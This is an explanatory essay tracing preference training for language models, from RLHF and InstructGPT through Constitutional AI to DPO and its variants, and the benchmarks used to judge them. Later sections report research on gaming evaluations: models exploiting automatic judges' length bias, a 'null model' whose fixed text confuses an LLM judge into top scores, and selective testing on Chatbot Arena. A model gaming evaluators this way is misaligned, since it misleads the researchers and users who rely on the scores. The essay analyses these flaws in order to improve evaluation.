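However, the deployed models weren't trained quite as the paper described. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announces the new default models and presents RLHF as the core technique, but a footnote says that the deployed versions used a "slightly different training method". OpenAI later disclosed that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were trained to imitate human-written answers and model answers that labelers had given the top rating. Neither was trained with a reward model or PPO. Text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, was the first in the series trained with PPO.

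OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, during NeurIPS (28 November to 9 December), where Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper was on the programme. InstructGPT's techniques became a core part of ChatGPT, according to freeCodeCamp, a site for programmers. ChatGPT's success gave other developers a strong reason to copy those techniques. But ChatGPT was also free, with a simple chat window and a stronger underlying model, so its popularity can't show that RLHF was better than other ways of training on preferences.

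### Constitutional AI

RLHF needs people to label harmful answers, which is slow, and the labels don't make clear what standard the model is learning. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced these labels with a short list of written principles that a model applies itself. Anthropic, where they worked, posted the preprint on 15 December 2022.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful response. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to criticize its answer and rewrite it. The new answer advises against hacking because it invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.

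The researchers had a model rewrite its answer to each of 182,831 prompts four times, choosing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model judges which better follows a randomly chosen principle. The label is the judge's probabilities for the two answers, rescaled to sum to 1, so probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B become a label of 75% A and 25% B. A reward model that fits this label exactly would score A higher by log 3, or about 1.1. The rest works like RLHF. Anthropic still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the method removed human labels only for harmlessness.

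Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to pairs of models and choose the better response, collecting 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The Constitutional AI models were more harmless than the RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness, and they almost never gave evasive answers.

The comparison with RLHF probably favored Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to choose thoughtful answers over evasive ones when both were equally harmless. But they had trained the RLHF model on older comparisons, collected without that instruction, which probably rewarded evasive answers. They acknowledge this. A fairer test would have used new human labels collected under the new instruction, but that would have reduced the savings that made the method attractive.

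Some parts of the method also mattered less than its name suggests. Using more principles didn't raise harmlessness scores, though the researchers expected it to make answers more varied. For large models, skipping the self-criticism and asking directly for a rewrite worked about as well. Too much training made the models preachy, and some responses to a question about white supremacy described the user as "valued and worthy".

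### Could a rejection have changed the outcome?

The table sets the date of each preprint beside its conference and the first known use of the method in a product.

| Method | Preprint | Conference | First known use in a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | NIPS 2017 | None in its original form |
| PPO | July 2017 | None known | For language models, probably text-davinci-003 (November 2022) |
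| Fine-tuning from preferences | September 2019 | None known | None in its original form |
| Learning to summarize | September 2020 | NeurIPS 2020 | None in its original form |
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | NeurIPS 2022 | January 2021 (example answers only), API default from January 2022 |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | None known | Anthropic's Claude (March 2023) |

Three of the six papers apparently never went through a conference, but laboratories still built on them. OpenAI's customers were already using the InstructGPT models when reviewers received the paper, and OpenAI would have been unlikely to withdraw the models if the paper had been rejected.

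The same people also carried the methods from one project to the next. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on the 2017, 2019 and 2020 preference papers. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, worked on InstructGPT. So did Amanda Askell, who then moved to Anthropic and worked on Constitutional AI with Amodei and Tom Brown, who had also worked on the 2017 paper. These researchers had seen the methods work in their own experiments, so they didn't need a reviewer's opinion to keep using them. Even if the hesitant reviewer in 2020 had kept the score at 2, at least four of the summarization paper's nine authors would probably still have gone on to work on InstructGPT.

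Review luck therefore had almost no effect on whether OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their own methods. It probably mattered little to other developers either, because they could try InstructGPT and ChatGPT before they had any reason to check where the paper had appeared. Princeton students presented the InstructGPT paper to a graduate class two weeks before the conference met (Wang and Chen, 2022).

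Conferences may still have influenced the laboratories' ideas and hiring. For their robotics experiments, Christiano and colleagues used an algorithm that Schulman and others had presented at ICML in 2015, and took their basic approach from earlier academic papers on learning from preferences. Other researchers extended the method after 2017, and *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites several of their papers, including PEBBLE and SURF, which reduce the amount of feedback needed. Students who write such papers learn skills that laboratories hire for, and an accepted paper helps them get noticed.

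This is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how many RLHF researchers were hired this way. The laboratories also had other ways to recruit. For example, OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT ends with a job advertisement. Luck in review should also affect a whole field's supply of researchers less than it affects one student's career.

Review noise might have mattered more for methods that the laboratories never tried. If an unknown team had proposed a simpler alternative to PPO in 2019 and given up after a rejection, OpenAI might never have heard of it.

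### Scrutiny outside conferences

Laboratories have continued to release alignment methods on their own schedule. In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment on its website and in a preprint. The method trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering, and OpenAI had already used it on its o-series reasoning models. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution* on its website, replacing a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways.

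What a laboratory releases determines how closely outsiders can check such work. Ziegler and colleagues published training code, a small trained model and some of their labels. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, which others could use to train their own reward models. For InstructGPT, OpenAI released sample outputs and sold access to the models. Anthropic published the principles and prompts for Constitutional AI, but readers can't use those to check the crowdworker results. Anyone can criticize the text of the 2026 constitution, but measuring how much it affects Claude's behavior would require training one model with it and a similar model without it, which few people outside a large laboratory can afford.

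Conference reviewers usually can't do this either, though a careful reviewer might have asked Bai and colleagues for an RLHF model trained on new labels.

Some outside criticism takes place on alignment forums such as LessWrong, where researchers and amateurs post and comment on work. Forum users noticed, for example, that OpenAI's description of its text-davinci models didn't match the InstructGPT paper. The paper's reviewers had little reason to check which models OpenAI was selling, but the mismatch mattered to anyone using those models to study the effects of RLHF.

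Forum comments can appear within hours, and readers can return to a post years later. LessWrong also holds an annual review in which users vote on posts that are at least a year old, so they can consider how well the ideas have held up. But no one has to read a post, and votes are visible, so early votes may influence later ones. Many users also share assumptions about which risks matter, which voting won't correct.

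## 2023 to 2024: DPO and the wave of variants that followed

After ChatGPT, many developers outside the large laboratories wanted to train models with RLHF, but few managed it. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce the method with open-source tools. Most open models called "aligned" had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

On 17 May 2023, *SLiC-HF* (Zhao et al., 2023) presented a simpler, competitive alternative to PPO that was easier to tune and needed less computing power. DPO, another simpler method, followed on 29 May. Developers adopted DPO far more widely, and most later methods in this family are modifications of it.

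### How DPO works

RLHF trains a model to earn a high reward without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a result that earlier researchers had already derived: this problem has an exact solution. For a reward *r* and a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible model is

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

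π₀ is again the starting model. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Solving the formula for *r* and substituting the result into the RLHF objective shows why this model is the best. The average reward minus the drift penalty becomes β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π‖π\*), where π is the model in training. The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* maximizes the objective.

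Suppose the kettle question has only two possible answers. The starting model writes A, the vinegar answer, 10% of the time and B, the list of brands, 90% of the time. Their rewards are 1.0 and 0.2, and β is 0.2. The factors are therefore e⁵ = 148.4 for A and e¹ = 2.72 for B. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 14.84 and 2.45, which add up to *Z* = 17.29, so the best model writes A 86% of the time and B 14% of the time.

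A real prompt has far too many possible answers to add up, so nobody can compute *Z*(*x*) exactly. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π\*(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

In the model of human choice that RLHF uses, the chance that a labeler prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log *Z*(*x*), and subtracting one from the other removes it:

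*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B) = β log(π\*(A|*x*)/π₀(A|*x*)) − β log(π\*(B|*x*)/π₀(B|*x*)).

In the example, A has become 8.58 times as likely and B 0.157 times as likely. The right-hand side is 0.2 × (2.15 + 1.85) = 0.8, which equals the difference between 1.0 and 0.2.

The last step is to put this difference into the loss that RLHF uses to train a reward model, with the model in training in place of π\*:

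loss = −log σ(β log(π(A|*x*)/π₀(A|*x*)) − β log(π(B|*x*)/π₀(B|*x*))).

Minimizing this loss trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers need only the model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and a set of labeled pairs. The model doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the predicted chance that the labeler prefers A is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes A 10 times as likely and B a tenth as likely. With β = 0.2, the difference is 0.2 × log 100 = 0.92, the predicted chance rises to 72% and the loss falls to 0.34. If training had instead made A a tenth as likely and B 10 times as likely, the predicted chance would be 28% and the loss 1.26. DPO weights each update by the probability the model gives to the wrong order, so the update would get about 2.5 times as much weight in the second case as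 in the first. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause a model's output to degenerate.

A weakness of the loss is that it depends only on how A's probability has changed relative to B's. If A became half as likely and B 200 times less likely, the loss would again be 0.34, although the model would now be less likely to write the good answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, note that researchers often see DPO lower the probability of the example answers. The trained model then tends to write things unlike any of the examples.

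The derivation also assumes that the network can match π\* exactly. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2026) show that DPO is generally not equivalent to RLHF for real language models, which have a limited number of parameters. DPO can then produce a model that is worse than the starting one, or that reverses the order of a preference.

### The first evidence for DPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, the model continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the team could measure how much reward each method gained for a given amount of drift from the starting model. DPO did better than PPO at every level of drift, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

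The second task was summarizing Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

The evidence on the third task, dialogue, was weaker. The team tried a public model that others had trained with PPO, but couldn't get it to outperform Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model with no preference training. So they compared DPO with a method that generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest, and DPO did about as well or better. This was a reasonable substitute, but it didn't show how DPO would compare with a well-tuned PPO system on general chat.

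### From preprint to standard tool

Rafailov and colleagues released DPO on 29 May 2023, and an ICML workshop featured an early version that summer. In August, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, added DPO to TRL, its free training library. NeurIPS reviewers and authors discussed that year's submissions until 31 August, and decisions came out in September.

DPO needed more than library support to become popular. Lambert recalls that people took until about the fall of 2023 to find the right data and settings. Hugging Face released Zephyr-β that October, and the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 2 in November. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 2, says these and a few other models "opened the floodgates of post-training research". *RLHF progress*, from his newsletter Interconnects, describes how Tülu 2 scaled DPO to 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the largest model in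 the original experiments.

NeurIPS (2023) announced its paper awards on 11 December, and DPO was one of two runners-up for the main award (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*). DPO's authors gave a talk three days later. One of them, Chelsea Finn, sat on the six-person awards committee, though the organizers say they took conflicts of interest into account.

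Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 came out after the DPO paper was accepted but before it won the award, so the award can't explain either model. Acceptance can't explain TRL's support for DPO, which came earlier still. Acceptance probably made little difference to the two models either, because Hugging Face had already put work into DPO by then and no one could have learned from a conference decision which data and settings to use.

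With worse luck, DPO could easily have had a less prominent place at the conference. Paper Copilot's *neurips 2023 statistics* lists 67 papers with talks, whose average ratings ran from 6.0 to 8.2 out of 10. DPO was one of them, so its reviewers must have been fairly positive. But the average poster was rated 5.8, barely below the lowest-rated talk. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees rarely agreed on which papers to highlight, so other reviewers might have liked DPO just as much and still given it a poster.

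The award may have helped DPO spread further in 2024, but Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 had given developers a better reason to use it. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a summary of the paper from the education site DAIR.AI, calls DPO the default alignment method of 2024 and lists Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, among the models that used it. Meta reported that it had also tried PPO, and that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better. Because Meta ran its own comparison, it had little need to rely on the conference's judgment.

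The companies with the strongest chatbots had less reason to switch to DPO. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* reports, based on many conversations, that the leading RLHF laboratories trained the reward model separately from the language model, which DPO doesn't allow. DPO's early success was therefore mostly among developers of open models. It also became a standard reference for researchers, and in March 2026 Paper Digest ranked it the second most influential NeurIPS 2023 paper.

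### What the variants change

DPO's loss fits on one line, and researchers soon began modifying it. By October 2024 there was enough work on data, theory and variants to fill *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO are among the best-known variants.

To compare them, write *h* for the quantity that DPO multiplies by β:

*h* = log(π(A|*x*)/π₀(A|*x*)) − log(π(B|*x*)/π₀(B|*x*)).

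DPO's loss is then −log σ(β*h*). It keeps falling as *h* grows, so if the data contain only one label for a pair, training can keep pushing the rejected answer's probability toward zero. IPO (identity preference optimization), which a team at Google DeepMind posted in October 2023, gives *h* a target instead:

loss = (*h* − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.2 the target is 2.5, so A should become about 12 times as likely relative to B. In the earlier example A had become 100 times as likely relative to B, so *h* was 4.6. DPO would keep pushing the two answers apart, while IPO would pull them back toward the target. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits IPO with reducing DPO's overfitting. The original IPO paper tested the idea only on small artificial problems, so it reported no gain on language models.

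Most companies don't collect pairs of answers, but many have users who click thumbs up or thumbs down on single ones. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this kind of data. They based it on prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In its simplest form, the loss for a good answer is

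loss = 1 − σ(β(log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)) − *z*)),

where the reference point *z* estimates how far the model has drifted on average. For a bad answer, the sign of everything inside σ is reversed. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so an example that the model finds very hard to fit, perhaps because someone mislabeled it, has little effect.

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or outperformed methods that train on preference pairs, for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They also conclude that no loss of this kind is best in every setting, which is an unusually modest claim for a paper introducing a new loss.

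Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in a single stage. Their loss rewards the model for imitating the preferred answer and adds a small penalty if the rejected answer is too likely:

loss = −log *P*(A) − λ log σ(log(odds(A)/odds(B))).

Here *P* is the answer's average probability per token (a geometric mean), the odds are *P*/(1 − *P*), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If *P* is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the penalty before weighting is −log 0.6 = 0.51. If *P* for B falls to 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.15. ORPO saves memory because it doesn't need a copy of the starting model.

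The ORPO paper reported that a model with 7 billion parameters scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers, beating some larger chat models. Those models also differed in starting point and training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from ORPO's loss function.

SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, addresses a mismatch between what DPO rewards and what a model writes. In the two-answer example, suppose training raises A from 10% to 20% and lowers B from 90% to 80%. DPO's implicit reward now ranks A above B, because A has gained and B has lost. But the model still writes B four times as often. SimPO drops the starting model and uses each answer's average log-probability per token:

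loss = −log σ((β/|A|) log π(A|*x*) − (β/|B|) log π(B|*x*) − γ),

where |A| and |B| are the lengths in tokens. Dividing by length keeps long answers from having an advantage or disadvantage just because they contain more tokens. The margin γ requires A to win by a certain amount. Suppose the averages are −1.0 for A and −1.2 for B, with β = 2 and γ = 0.5. A leads by 0.4, which is less than the margin, so the loss is still 0.74.

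Meng and colleagues report that SimPO's largest gains over DPO across several settings were 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder prompts. They also used SimPO to further train Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which rose from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. This is good evidence that the extra training helped, but they compared the result with the original Gemma model, not with one that had received the same training with DPO.

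Many other variants followed the same pattern. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) requires a bigger gap when one answer is much better than the other, and reports significant gains over DPO, especially with few pairs. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) changes both the loss and how developers choose the pairs, and reports beating DPO and SLiC. As late as July 2026, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization* reported better results than several versions of DPO on data with wrong labels. One of its two tests used the Reddit summaries from the original DPO experiments.

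### Delays in review

Public records show when most of these papers appeared at a conference, but they cover rejections poorly. Few authors let NeurIPS publish the reviews of a rejected paper. For 2023, Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2023 Venue Overview* has ratings for 3,395 of 12,345 submissions. All but about 176 of those 3,395 were accepted papers, so ratings are missing for about 98% of the submissions that NeurIPS didn't accept. If NeurIPS rejected a rival to DPO that year and its authors gave up, its reviews were probably never made public.

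Few rejections are public, but their scores still overlap considerably with those of accepted papers. Some papers accepted as posters had average ratings as low as 3.7, while at least one rejected paper had a 6.5. A preference-training paper with a middling score could have been accepted or rejected.

| Method | First preprint | Main conference |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | May 2023 | None known |
| DPO | May 2023 | NeurIPS, December 2023 |
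| IPO | October 2023 | AISTATS, May 2024 |
| KTO | February 2024 | ICML, July 2024 |
| ORPO | March 2024 | EMNLP, November 2024 |
| SPPO | May 2024 | ICLR, April 2025 |
| SimPO | May 2024 | NeurIPS, December 2024 |
| α-DPO | October 2024 | ICML, July 2025 |

Two of these methods seem to have been delayed. SPPO trains a model on repeated contests between its own answers. Its paper, *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* by Wu, Sun and colleagues, appeared at ICML 2024 and NeurIPS 2024, apparently in workshops both times. It then appeared as a main-conference poster at ICLR in April 2025, almost a year after the preprint. Workshops accept unfinished work and usually allow authors to submit it elsewhere, so the workshop appearances don't show that any main conference had rejected the paper.

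The evidence for a rejection is a little stronger for α-DPO, which adjusts SimPO's margin for each pair. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote *α-DPO* in the template for ICLR 2025 submissions, but the method appeared at ICML 2025 instead, as *AlphaDPO*. Most likely, ICLR rejected the paper or its authors withdrew it after poor reviews, though they may have used the template without submitting.

α-DPO remained part of research despite both delays, and Fan and colleagues still used it as a main point of comparison in 2026. SimPO, which had no apparent delay, has probably had more influence. Paper Digest ranked it fifth among NeurIPS 2024 papers, even though it was only a poster. But α-DPO refines SimPO and came out more than four months later, so it would probably have had less influence even if it had been accepted promptly.

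A delay in conference publication can matter little once developers have a preprint. In April 2024, for example, Hugging Face and its partners released a 141-billion-parameter model they had trained with ORPO, one month after the ORPO preprint appeared and seven months before the conference.

SLiC-HF and DPO look like a more promising comparison because they appeared in the same month with similar aims. DPO got a talk and an award, while SLiC-HF seems never to have appeared at a conference. However, DPO also had an elegant derivation linking it to RLHF, and libraries supported it before NeurIPS made its decision. SLiC-HF's preprint lists no conference, so it may never have been submitted to one.

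These cases are too few and too varied to show how much a delay reduces adoption. They also leave out any method whose authors gave up after a rejection. But they show that developers will adopt a preference method before any conference has accepted it.

### Why researchers kept writing new losses

DPO's settings can matter more than the reported differences between losses. Fan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier paper in which raising one setting, β, from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the win rate from 7% to 31% on pairs where the preferred answer was much better than the other. On pairs with similar answers, the same change lowered the win rate from 43% to 33%. SimPO's largest reported gains over DPO were about 7 points, though on different tests and models. A careless choice of β for DPO could therefore make a new loss look better than it is.

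SimPO also needs tuning. In Fan and colleagues' experiment on pairs with similar answers, lowering the margin γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49%. Most of the gain came from moving away from the extreme setting of 6, since a margin of 3 already gave 47%.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found, in theory and in experiments, that DPO's performance depends mostly on the quality of the preferred answers and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. A team with a limited budget might therefore gain more by improving its preferred answers than by switching to a new loss. Lambert's account of 2023 supports this, since it describes DPO becoming popular when people found the right data and settings for the original loss.

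Conference review may discourage work that tunes existing methods. In 2023 NeurIPS asked reviewers to rate each paper's contribution separately from its soundness and presentation. A new loss has a name, a formula and often a proof, so its contribution is easy to see. A paper that finds a better β for DPO may be more useful to developers, but reviewers could easily call it incremental. A win on a standard benchmark also gives reviewers a simple reason to accept a paper, even if the benchmark is flawed.

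Some papers turn a finding about settings or data into a new method. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues found that the best β depends on the data, and proposed a version of DPO that adjusts β during training. Fan and colleagues found that SimPO's two settings are hard to choose together, and proposed a loss with only one. Presenting a finding as a new method may help in review, but automatic tuning is also useful. Some new losses also fix real problems. Gopalan and colleagues' analysis of where DPO fails led to AuxDPO, and ICLR chose the paper for a talk in 2026.

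NeurIPS accepted the 2020 paper on learning to summarize even though its area chair saw little technical novelty in it, which is some evidence that reviewers don't insist on novelty. The reviews of most DPO variants would be a better test, but a fair test would also need the reviews of rejected papers on data and tuning, and most of those reviews are private.

A simpler explanation is that a new loss is easy to try. Guo and colleagues say that DPO's simplicity inspired many variants. With the TRL library, a researcher can switch between several losses by changing one setting and write a new one in a few lines of code. Public preference data and open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are enough for an experiment. By contrast, collecting better data requires writing or buying thousands of answers, and a careful study of settings requires training the same model many times. Researchers would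 therefore probably write many new losses even if conferences didn't reward novelty.

New losses are easy to try, so people try many of them, and selective publication may explain why nearly every published variant beats DPO. If 20 teams each invented a loss no better than DPO, and each had a one-in-ten chance of a convincing win, two teams on average would have a success to report. The other 18 would have a negative result, which conferences rarely accept, and most would probably drop the project. Readers would see two improvements and no failures. Some variants may be real improvements, but a list of published wins is weak evidence for any of them.

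Better comparisons would help, but Alfano, Sapora and colleagues write in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* that evaluating these methods on language models is prohibitively expensive and that the results are noisy, since they also depend on the model's size and settings. They therefore built a cheaper set of tests from simulated robotics tasks and used it to develop a new family of losses.

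## 2023 to 2026: benchmarks become the shared evidence of reviewers and users

Papers on new preference losses mostly rely on the same few tests. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, three of the best known, appeared in 2023, and each turns a model's open-ended answers into a single number. Reviewers see that number in the submission and developers see it in the preprint, so a flaw in a benchmark can mislead both groups.

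### How answers become a score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two of the three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, math and coding, each with a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers out of 10, and the average is the model's score.

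Chatbot Arena uses human judges. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. The site converts the votes into ratings with the same formula that RLHF uses to train a reward model. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

AlpacaEval has 805 fixed prompts. In the version most papers use, GPT-4 Turbo writes a baseline answer to each prompt and also acts as the judge, estimating the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

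Automatic judges are popular because they are cheap and usually agree with people. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With ties included and those changed verdicts counted as ties, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts.

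### How a paper claims an improvement

A team with a new loss usually trains copies of an open model with that loss and several older ones, then compares their scores. Fan and colleagues did this for ξ-DPO in 2026, following the setup of the SimPO and α-DPO papers. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model began with a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 24.0%. DPO raised it to 40.2%, SimPO to 43.8% and ξ-DPO to 47.1%.

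The same four models all scored between 8.0 and 8.2 on MT-Bench, so the claimed improvement depends almost entirely on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points from the sampling of prompts, not counting any variation between training runs. A 3-point lead is therefore modest evidence that a new loss is better.

### The reward for longer answers

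Automatic judges tend to favor long answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time, but still favored extra detail. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was told to be as detailed as possible.

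AlpacaEval's developers had originally left length alone because people showed a similar preference. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, they saw that models could exploit the bias in ways that probably wouldn't work on people. Dubois and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

chance of winning = σ(model quality + length effect + prompt difficulty)

The length effect depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, and levels off when the difference is large. Setting this effect to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the two instructions. AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

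Some open models with preference training fell in the ranking. One Mistral model trained with DPO and another trained with KTO each dropped eight places, and their answers were about a quarter longer than the baseline's. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline, rose five places. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that open models had exploited the length bias.

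Answer length can decide which method wins. Suppose method A is slightly better than method B, so that quality and prompt difficulty add up to −0.3 for A and −0.4 for B. If both wrote answers as long as the baseline's, A would win σ(−0.3) = 42.6% of the time and B σ(−0.4) = 40.1%. But B has learned to write longer answers, which adds 0.38 to its total and raises its win rate to σ(−0.02) = 49.5%. B would then lead by 7 points in a paper that reports raw win rates, but trail by 2.5 in one that corrects for length.

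Fan and colleagues' results contain real reversals of this kind.

| Starting model | DPO, raw | SimPO, raw | DPO, corrected | SimPO, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 38.1% | 38.0% | 40.2% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B), pairs chosen by a stronger reward model | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral (7B) | 17.9% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 30.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 66.9% | 65.0% | 70.4% | 72.4% |

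DPO has the higher raw win rate on three of the four starting models, though the first is nearly a tie. SimPO has the higher length-corrected win rate on all four. Which number is more useful depends on why the answers are long. The correction removes some real quality if users want the extra detail, but the raw score rewards padding if the extra length adds nothing.

The correction doesn't remove every effect of length. In a 2024 experiment in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, changing the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. AlpacaEval's documentation also warns that automatic judges may favor style over factual accuracy, and that the benchmark doesn't measure the risks a model could pose.

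### A high score without an answer

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a much cruder way to win. They submitted "null models", which return the same fixed text whatever the question. Texts that only urged the judge to choose them won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval. The team then wrote a text that confused the judge about which parts of its input were the answers. This text scored higher than the best verified models on all three benchmarks they tried.

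| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Anyone who read the outputs would notice this trick at once, and nothing suggests that a preference-training paper has used it. But a method that learns from an automatic judge's preferences might accidentally learn to exploit the same weakness in milder ways that would be much harder to notice. ICLR chose the paper for a talk in 2025, so reviewers have had a good chance to learn about the problem.

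### Selective testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes rather than an automatic judge, but developers can still choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 2 million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and released only the best. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

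Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest score is likely to be too high because the winner was probably lucky. To measure this, the team submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. In the team's simulations, testing 10 or 20 versions raised the best score by 50 to 100 points.

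Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical models' scores had overlapping margins of error, about 20 points either way. It said any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated gain depended on how different the team assumed the versions were. In Arena's own simulation, picking the best of 50 identical models after 3,000 votes added about 11 points, and new votes would gradually remove that gain.

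A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the top-rated of 50 equally good models would on average be overrated by 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. A lead of that size corresponds to winning only 52% of votes instead of 50%.

Arena's reply is less convincing about versions that really differ. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but "best" here means the version that Arena's voters like most, and more votes can't correct for tastes that the voters share. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained that Arena's first response didn't address the incentive to test dozens of versions and publish only one score.

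Developers may also be able to train toward those tastes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. Arena points out that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and an automatic judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the win rate would rise as much with human voters. Developers also had unequal access to Arena data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%.

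Both sides had something at stake. The researchers acknowledge that many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Arena now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Its plans didn't include publishing every private score, the researchers' main proposal.

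### Safety benchmarks that track capability

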